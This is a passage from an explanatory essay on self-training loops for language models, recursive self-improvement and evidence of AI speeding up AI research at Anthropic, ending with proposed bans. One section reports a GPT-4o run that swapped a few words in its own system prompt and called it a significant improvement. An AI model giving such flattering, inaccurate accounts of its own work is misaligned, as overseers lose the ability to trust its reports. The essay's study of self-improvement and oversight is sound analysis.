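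Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is weaker. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its solutions, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

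The strength of that conclusion depends on the choice of $k$. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so they limit $k to numbers of attempts that a laboratory could afford. There is no sharp boundary between a new ability and a very large gain in reliability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, pass@256 will count the problem as newly solvable, although the base model could in principle have produced the same solution.

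### Sharpening

Researchers use "sharpening" to mean concentrating probability on outputs that a model already favours. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the word for loops in which the model judges its own responses. Training teaches the model to produce in one attempt what it could previously find only by sampling many responses and picking the one it rated best.

Reinforcement learning with an answer key also sharpens a model, and in a simplified case it is easy to see why. Suppose training could adjust a separate score $z_y$ for each response $y$, with higher scores meaning higher probability. (Formally, $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{z_y}$.) The policy gradient then changes each score in proportion to

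$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,(r(y) - p),$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the model's chance of success. Imagine a geometry problem that the model solves with algebra 20% of the time and by drawing an extra line 2% of the time. Both methods are correct, so $p = 0.22$. The algebraic solution gets a push of $0.20 \times 0.78 = 0.156$, and the drawing gets 0.0156. Training rewards both, but it strengthens the common method ten times as much, and the gap widens with every step.

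This does no harm on a problem that both methods solve. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, and on another problem the drawing may be the only method that works. If the drawing's probability on that problem drops from 2% to 0.02%, pass@1 falls by less than two points, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 5%.

Less random output is only part of the explanation, though. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to small samples, which can commit a model to the wrong approach on problems at the edge of its ability. According to this account, sharpening helps with easy problems, but on borderline problems the model needs to keep trying different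 approaches.

### What eight samples can teach

A loop can also stall because its samples contain nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight samples. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. GRPO provides no training signal when all eight answers are wrong or all eight are correct, so only groups with a mixture are useful.

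| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that eight samples include right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, more of them become too easy to teach it anything, and it may never solve the hardest ones even once.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured this during a run of 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0% of the training at the start and 64.3% by the end. Accuracy on new problems levelled off after about five passes, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. On two harder tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256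 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They argue that most of this training could not have raised pass@256. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If a model has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost exactly 1, and improving the single-attempt chance raises it by practically nothing. For a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a small increase in that chance raises pass@256 by about 198 times as much. Doubling the chance to two in a thousand raises pass@256 from 23% to 40%. Most of the effort in ordinary training therefore goes to problems where it can improve pass@1 but not pass@256, which makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

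### Training on the problems a model fails

A fall in pass@256 could hide new abilities if the model learns to solve some problems while forgetting how to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

Part of this movement could be luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next test without having learned anything. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems for which all eight of the current model's samples were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Training only on problems the model already solved could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger when the model's success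 rate on those problems was higher.

A model can learn from a group of eight answers even when all of them are wrong. GRPO gives every answer in such a group a score of zero, but a program can instead give each wrong answer a fixed negative reward. This makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model hasn't yet found. The penalty doesn't directly show the model which answers are correct.

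The researchers then built a method that gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight samples. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more questions out of 30. Of the other three tests, it rose by 0.4 points on one and 0.2 on another, and stayed the same on the third. The method clearly prevented the usual loss, but the evidence that it added ability beyond the base model's is much weaker. The method was also somewhat less accurate on single attempts, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 compared with GRPO's 77.5%.

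In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also separated easy problems from hard ones. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different parts of MATH and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
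| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training only on hard problems largely avoided the losses, but its gains were small. Training for four times as many steps lowered overall pass@128 because the model got worse at easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. Luck alone would produce some rise on these problems, since they were chosen because the base model failed them. But luck would not explain why training only on hard problems did better on them than training on all problems, or why the gain grew with more training.

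Nguyen and colleagues use this to reconcile Yue's result with *ProRL* (2025), which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve more problems. They point out that the gains in *ProRL* appeared on unfamiliar tasks where the base model did badly. A model has little to forget on such tasks, so new solutions outnumber lost ones. In mathematics, where the model has already learned a lot from pretraining, forgetting can hide the gains.

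They attribute the difficulty to pretraining. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, they made some digits much more common than others during pretraining, then applied GRPO. Coverage (their term for pass@k) shrank when they started from the pretrained network but not when they started from random weights. Digit recognition is very different from mathematical reasoning, but the result fits one contrast Yue and colleagues draw with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and surpassed human level. A language model needs pretraining to find any sensible solutions among so many possible texts, but pretraining may also keep its samples close to what it has already learned.

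Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the models they examined much less than fine-tuning did. Extrapolating in a straight line from the base model closely approximated each reinforcement-trained model, but not the fine-tuned ones. However, one of the fine-tuned models was distilled from R1, so part of the difference may come from learning another model's solutions rather than from fine-tuning itself.

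A little outside help can make the hardest problems usable for training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem. They picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten just out of reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these. Then they ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 over five models was 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

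A few dozen examples, followed by reinforcement learning, can expand the set of problems a model solves within 256 attempts. This doesn't show that a model can make the same progress alone, because a teacher supplied solutions to the problems the model had failed to solve.

### When the model checks its own answers

All of these experiments used answer keys. If the model judges its own answers instead, its progress also depends on the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy gained by discarding the answers it judges to be wrong.

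Suppose 25% of a model's answers are correct, and its own check keeps every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4} = 0.45,$$

so the gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model's new answers have the same mixture of right and wrong as the ones it kept. What happens next depends on why the check let some wrong answers through.

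- If it misses 40% of wrong answers at random, accuracy goes from 25% to 45%, then 68%, then 84%.
- If it always accepts certain kinds of mistake and always rejects the others, accuracy goes from 25% to 45% and stays there. Only the mistakes it can't recognise are left, and the gap is zero.

The check has the same error rate in the first round of both cases, so measuring the gap once cannot show how much a loop will improve a model. Real models probably fall between the two cases. Some start with no gap, like the model in the eigenvalue experiment, whose own probabilities did not help pick out its best answers.

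Some models have improved even with random rewards, which makes it harder to tell what a rise in pass@1 means. If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong responses earn the same on average, so plain policy gradient updates average out to zero, as they do in training on unfiltered outputs. Chance differences between batches, and GRPO's limits on how far each probability can move, can still change the weights. But coin tosses contain no information about which answers are correct, so any lasting gain must come from habits the model already had.

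One such habit is how the model formats its answer. A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as a box, and marks a correct solution wrong if the answer is somewhere else. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test. They interpret part of the gain from short training runs as better instruction-following. Yue and colleagues mention that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples. Part of a large jump in pass@1 may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

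### Giving the model harder tasks

If a loop stalls because its problems have become too easy or are still too hard, new problems of the right difficulty might keep it going. To get such problems, Absolute Zero rewards a model for writing tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

Schröder tested a loop in which the set of tasks grew with each round. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, wrote short Lua programs and predicted the output of each one four times. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program and its actual output from the Lua interpreter went into the training set. The model trained on 300 programs in the first round, 900 in the second and 2,100 in the third, and proposed new programs after each round.

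The interpreter supplied the correct output even for programs that the model had never predicted correctly, which avoided the problem of eight failures in a row. The procedure was only partly a self-training loop, because the model wrote the questions but learned from the interpreter's answers. In an earlier series of experiments, Schröder used reinforcement learning on the model's own predictions. The model gained only two to four items out of 889 in the first round and did not reliably improve afterwards.

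The first test used 889 programs that the base model had consistently failed to predict. In the final test setting, the base model got 12 right, while models trained for three rounds averaged 219. But testing a model on its own past failures exaggerates its later progress, so Schröder drew 2,340 new programs without checking how the base model did on them. He also trained separate models for a single round on programs the base model had proposed.

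| Training programs | Proposed over successive rounds | Proposed by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

The gain in the first round disappeared, but accuracy still doubled over three rounds. Most of this improvement seems to come from the amount of training data, since a single round with the same number of programs did nearly as well. The 2.1-point difference between the two has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so Schröder calls it inconclusive. The experiment also did not test whether harder programs were responsible. A program that the model predicts correctly 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four attempts and joining the training set.

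The results also don't show an ability beyond the base model's. All of these models answered without writing out any reasoning. When Schröder allowed the original Qwen3-4B to reason first, it got at least 47.3% right. Training had therefore enabled the model to answer immediately a fraction of the problems it could already solve by reasoning. A related loop showed no gain on larger coding tasks, and neither did an attempt to train a 27-billion-weight model on its own work as an agent.

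### Revising prompts instead of weights

Two other studies from 2026 had models revise their own prompts. The revisions did not change the models' weights, so these were not self-training loops, although headlines could easily call them "self-improving AI" too.

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) gave models ten examples of another model's work, with each answer marked right or wrong, and asked them to write a prompt that would help that model do better. Each model then saw the results of its prompt and revised it. Almost every average gain was below three percentage points. The exception was an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which gained about nine points on a planning test after starting with weak prompts.

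Before this, the researchers had used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts. Its revisions of the untrained copy's prompts added 9.6 points on a set of puzzles, compared with 2.8 for revisions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Revising its own prompts helped much less. Each model made only one revision, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen over many rounds.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) started six models with empty system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Each model could rewrite its prompt, test the new version in conversations, and then keep revising or stop. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in all nine of its runs, typically within three revisions, and rejected 71.6% of its own drafts. GPT-4o rejected 3.6% and stopped in only one run. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run to 101 versions. In version 50, the model replaced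 "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement. Stroganov found that the revisions in this run made no measurable difference to the model's behaviour.

The runs had no outside score to improve, so they mainly show when different models stop. They also show how a model without such a score can keep approving changes that achieve nothing. A better prompt could still help a model use abilities it already has, but only while the prompt is in place.

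### What each side now concedes

Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning makes models much more accurate on single attempts. They limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model. They found that using 32 samples per problem instead of eight slightly improved pass@k, and they suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new ways of reasoning.

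Their critics accept much of the original finding. Chen, Zheng and colleagues agree that standard training lowers pass@k at large $k$, and explain why. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the gains on hard problems are small and that models forget easier ones. Cai and colleagues agree that a model gets no useful reward from problems it always fails. But they dispute that a lower total means the model has gained no new ability. They have good evidence that models can learn to solve some problems they previously failed hundreds of times. It is still uncertain whether a model can keep doing this over many rounds without a teacher. Most of the experiments also used models with eight billion weights or fewer.

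The dispute also matters less in practice than it may seem. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer among 255 wrong ones. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 percentage points between their trained models' accuracy on one attempt and the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Closing that gap would produce a far more capable model, even if the base model could already solve all the same problems given enough attempts.

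Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 61% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The model could already do each step, but it may now be able to dependably finish a task that it couldn't before.

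## Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

An unreliable model rarely finishes a long task such as writing and testing the code for an AI training run. If a self-training loop makes a model dependable at such work, the model can help its developers build a better training loop. That would be recursive self-improvement, where an AI system improves the methods for building AI systems, so that each gain can speed up the next. AlphaZero got better at chess during training, but this wasn't recursive self-improvement, because its skill at chess didn't help anyone write a better version of AlphaZero.

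### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument does not establish how much better each design would be or how long it would take. The explosion may never happen if each design is harder to improve than the last.

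Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, built on Good's idea by distinguishing between getting better at a task and getting better at making improvements. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can improve itself without getting better at making improvements. If a new compiler produces programs that run 20% faster, its developers can run it on its own code, and it will then work 20% faster too. But it will still produce the same output as before, so a second pass gains nothing.

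Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, and its progress tends to level off. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the improvement mechanism. They place nearly all the papers they surveyed in the bounded group, which includes STaR and most of the other loops described so far.

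### A loop with a fixed method

A small model shows why bounded loops level off. Let $C_n$ be a model's skill after $n$ rounds, on an invented scale where 1 is the best that the model and its search can achieve together. If each round of training closes half the remaining gap, then

$$C_{n+1} = C_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - C_n).$$

Skill starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in the first three rounds. The first round adds 0.4 and the third only 0.1. After ten rounds, skill is above 0.999 and further training adds almost nothing.

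A fixed ceiling doesn't fit expert iteration well, because the search improves along with the network. Suppose instead that the search always gets halfway from the model's current skill to perfect play, and that training closes half the gap between the model and its search. If perfect play is 1, skill goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.55 and 0.66. The gains shrink each round even though the target rises. Real loops can also speed up at first, when a network has to learn some basics before its search is much use. None of this changes the method, which people fixed in advance when they chose the game, the training code and the amount of search.

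### A process that speeds itself up

Now let $C$ be the capability of AI systems at AI research, and suppose that the speed of progress depends on it:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^r.$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ describes how strongly the speed depends on the capability already reached. If $r = 0$, capability has no effect on the pace and grows by the same amount every year. For a positive $r$, each gain speeds up the work, and the solution is

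$$C(t) = \left[C_0^{\,1-r} + (1-r)kt\right]^{1/(1-r)} \quad (r \neq 1), \qquad C(t) = C_0e^{kt} \quad (r = 1).$$

These equations imply very different futures. The table compares them by how long each doubling of capability takes, with the first doubling set at 12 months in every case.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 months |
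| $r = 1$ | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| $r = 2$ | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 months |

With $r = 2$, the equation gives infinite capability after 24 months, but in reality chips, electricity or undiscovered ideas would run out first, and the equation would stop applying. It can still describe a period in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. With $r = 0.5$, AI systems also speed up their own development, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the process is recursive without being explosive.

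Whether $r$ is above or below 1 depends on two opposing effects. More capable systems make research faster, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further doubling takes more research. Suppose the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. If the better systems make research 1.8 times as fast, the doubling will take $1.5/1.8 = 0.83$ times as long, so $r$ is about 1.26. If they make it only 1.3 times as fast, the doubling will take 1.15 times as long, and $r$ is about 0.79.

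The value of $r$ also depends on the scale. A program that gains 100 Elo points every month improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because they multiply by the same factor each month. A claim that progress is "exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies what is growing.

### Which model fits a real loop

A loop belongs with the first model if its limits stay fixed or if the skill it teaches cannot help change them. AlphaZero meets both conditions. R1-Zero learned mathematics and programming, which are useful for AI research, but it trained on problems and answer keys that DeepSeek had prepared and had no way to apply what it learned to its own training program.

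Some newer loops are harder to classify because the model gets better at one part of the improvement process. SEAL trains a model to write better material for its own fine-tuning, and the self-rewarding model became a slightly better judge of its own answers. These loops are recursive in a narrow sense. But in both cases people set the update rule and the overall procedure, and the model could not change them. Those fixed parts would probably limit its improvement eventually.

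The second model applies only if a system's gains help with whatever is limiting progress at the time, which might be the verifier, the supply of hard problems, the training code or the efficient use of chips. A person or program also has to put the improvements into use, and the effect has to continue from one generation to the next, because a one-off speed-up only raises $k$.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

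Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted it because he expected capable AI to need many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no one project could quickly assemble. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in a post that human knowledge was not the barrier Hanson had taken it to be. The program had learned Go without the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it played better than its predecessors with a simpler design.

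Yudkowsky acknowledged that his case for an intelligence explosion had relied on recursive self-improvement, which he did not claim AlphaGo Zero was doing. He pointed out that computer Go had still gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years. If simpler designs and self-play can produce gains like that, rapid progress doesn't require a system that redesigns itself.

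Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought it gave little evidence of how many such tools a system would need to match people across all tasks.

The fixed-method model supports part of each position. A loop can quickly pass human level and still level off later, so Yudkowsky was right that speed and recursion are separate, and a fast rise is not evidence of a coming explosion. Later work challenges both men's views. The same kind of training now improves language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks, which makes the tool look more general than Hanson suggested. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so human knowledge was very useful in this wider domain.

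Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, distinguished more explicitly between ordinary training and true self-improvement in an interview for *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). He accepted that "a kind of self-improvement" happens in ordinary machine learning, because a system gets better at its task during training. In true self-improvement, a system can change its own design. The systems of the time needed a person to supply new code and a new training algorithm before they could make a dramatic advance. The article uses AlphaZero as an example of a powerful but narrow system. Kumar's quoted remarks do not mention AlphaZero by name, but under his distinction it does not improve itself in the relevant sense.

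Kumar thought recursive self-improvement could plausibly lead to very capable AI if highly competent agents are possible and a series of local improvements can reach them. He considered both assumptions mostly uncontroversial. They don't determine how fast the process would go, since a path made of small improvements could have an $r$ well below 1.

His test is also harder to apply now than it was in 2019. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol can write most of the code for training a small model, so a person no longer has to write it, though the model the agents train is not the one they run on.

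### How self-training can feed a recursive process

A bounded loop can contribute to a larger process in two ways. The model's outputs can become training data for its successor, and people can use the model's learned skills to help develop that successor.

In a January 2025 online comment about the first route, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the value of a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 lay in the data it could generate for the next model. When o1 solves a hard problem after many false starts, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the successor on the clean solution. The successor then finds the answer more directly, leaving more computation for harder problems. This is expert iteration spread over several products. Gwern was inferring OpenAI's practice from outside the company, but DeepSeek reported using a version of this method, retraining its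 base model on filtered solutions from an intermediate version of R1.

On its own, though, this route can still lead to a ceiling if the verifier and the problems stay the same.

The second route could raise the ceiling. Suppose a loop has reached 0.9 on the scale from the first model. Engineers then use the trained model to help build a better verifier and a set of harder problems, which raises the ceiling from 1 to 2. The next model starts at 0.9 and goes to 1.45, 1.73 and 1.86. Each loop levels off, but the series can keep improving as long as someone keeps raising the ceiling. The series counts as recursive only to the extent that the models speed up the work of raising it. If the engineers would have done that work just as quickly without the models, the result is ordinary progress that includes self-training.

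*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, combines both routes. A fictional company uses each generation of its AI agents to speed up research on the next, beginning with a 50% increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. It also has its agents spend a lot of computation on hard tasks, then trains them to reach similar results with less, which the scenario compares to the training of AlphaGo. The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not evidence that events will go this way. But it does show that the argument needs little more than a self-training loop that works on code and a company that uses the result.

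There is evidence that models have taken over much of the coding. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster once Claude could work alone for longer. The essay adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

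Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how eight times as much code would affect research. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. This result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

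The published code counts do not measure how much of this coding skill came from self-training. Developers have good reason to use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on code, because tests can check the results, but Anthropic's models also learned from a vast quantity of human code.

### Systems that change code instead of weights

A system can also improve itself without training. Chen and colleagues use the word "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and the program that coordinates them. An agent can read and edit its harness much as a programmer would, so they regard such editing as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

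The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a coding agent and repeats a three-step cycle.

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have the agent propose and make a change to its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming tasks and, if it still works, add it to the archive.

The archive keeps some versions with mediocre scores, because a change that doesn't help at once may lead to a better one later. Over 80 cycles, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent never changed. This is arguably recursive because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also make better edits. People still wrote the rules for choosing agents from the archive and supplied the tests, and the underlying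 model limits how much a better harness can improve the agent.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, searches for better programs of many kinds. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a program, an automatic check scores the results, and the best versions go into the prompt for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which cut the model's training time by about 1%. In this case, an AI system improved the process that produces AI systems like it. Ten improvements of that size would cut training time by a little under 10%. The gains would add up without accelerating, unless slightly shorter training runs made the next discovery easier to find.

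A self-training loop and the Darwin Gödel Machine both propose, check and select, like the loop in the baker's rolls example, but they store the improvement in different places. The self-training loop stores it in the weights, where it is available for every new problem but hard to read. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores it in code that a person can inspect and copy to another agent.

### How fast AI research is going

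In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry.

Anthropic published a measure of it the same month. According to the company, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The figure measures who directs the work, so it can rise quickly without research getting any faster.

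Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, instead sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

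In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

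METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to the use of AI in research. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

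The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In the findings that Zvi quotes, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to about 1.7 without the most recent of the models that Anthropic had not released.

Brinsa points out that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change.

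METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR agreed hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but did not think they explained why it had lasted.

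Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

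A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a system card stating, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model, while the one to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

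### What the figures measure

The published numbers for Anthropic range from less than 2 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

| What the figure describes | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% | Whether the work goes faster |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Quality, and work other than coding |
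| Output per researcher, inferred from the code | More than 2 times | Whether the new code is as good and as concise |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | About 12 times | Whether the models improve faster |
| Rise in benchmark scores per year | 1.9 times the earlier rate | What caused it, and progress on open-ended work |

The staff estimates come from informal polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

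Even if the staff are right, a factor of 12 for individuals is compatible with a factor of 2 for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a new model twelve times as fast, and the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as ever. The whole project then takes

$$0.45 + \frac{0.55}{12} \approx 0.50$$

of the original time. If AI did its part of the work instantly, the project would still take 45% of the original time, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.2. (The 55% is invented.) To go beyond that, AI has to take over more kinds of work or shorten the waiting. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in that finding.

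A doubling of the pace also doesn't show which growth model applies. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, every year. If AI gave research a one-off boost, this pace will continue. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next such step will take six months and the one after that three months. A single change of slope in October 2025 fits both models, and telling them apart would require measuring the pace at several levels of capability. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

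People are still part of the process. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. On 30 November, Amodei announced a waiting period before new models may help build their successors. He wrote that models could not yet build them without people but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

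None of these figures isolates the contribution of self-training. If engineers use Claude to make pretraining more efficient, benchmark scores may rise faster even though no model has learned from its own outputs. Self-training can also raise scores without AI helping with the research. Before METR's report came out, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the related possibility that models might be learning general skills for acting as agents, which would speed up progress on tests of those skills even if the company's researchers were no more productive than before. Separating the two effects would require comparing models developed with the same AI assistance, with and without training on filtered outputs.

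## What proposed bans say, applied to six cases

A developer has to be able to read a rule against self-improving AI and tell whether it allows a particular training run, so the rule cannot depend on the kind of measurements that Anthropic and METR found hard to make. Scientists, campaigners, members of Congress and the head of Anthropic have proposed rules, and six cases help show how much they differ.

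1. A chess program learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.
2. A small language model learns arithmetic by STaR, from its own correct solutions.
3. A firm regularly fine-tunes its customer-service model on the replies that customers rated best.
4. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with answer keys or tests.
5. A frontier model does the same, but also writes the tasks, as the small model in Absolute Zero did.
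6. A new frontier model designs its successor's training and writes the code for it.

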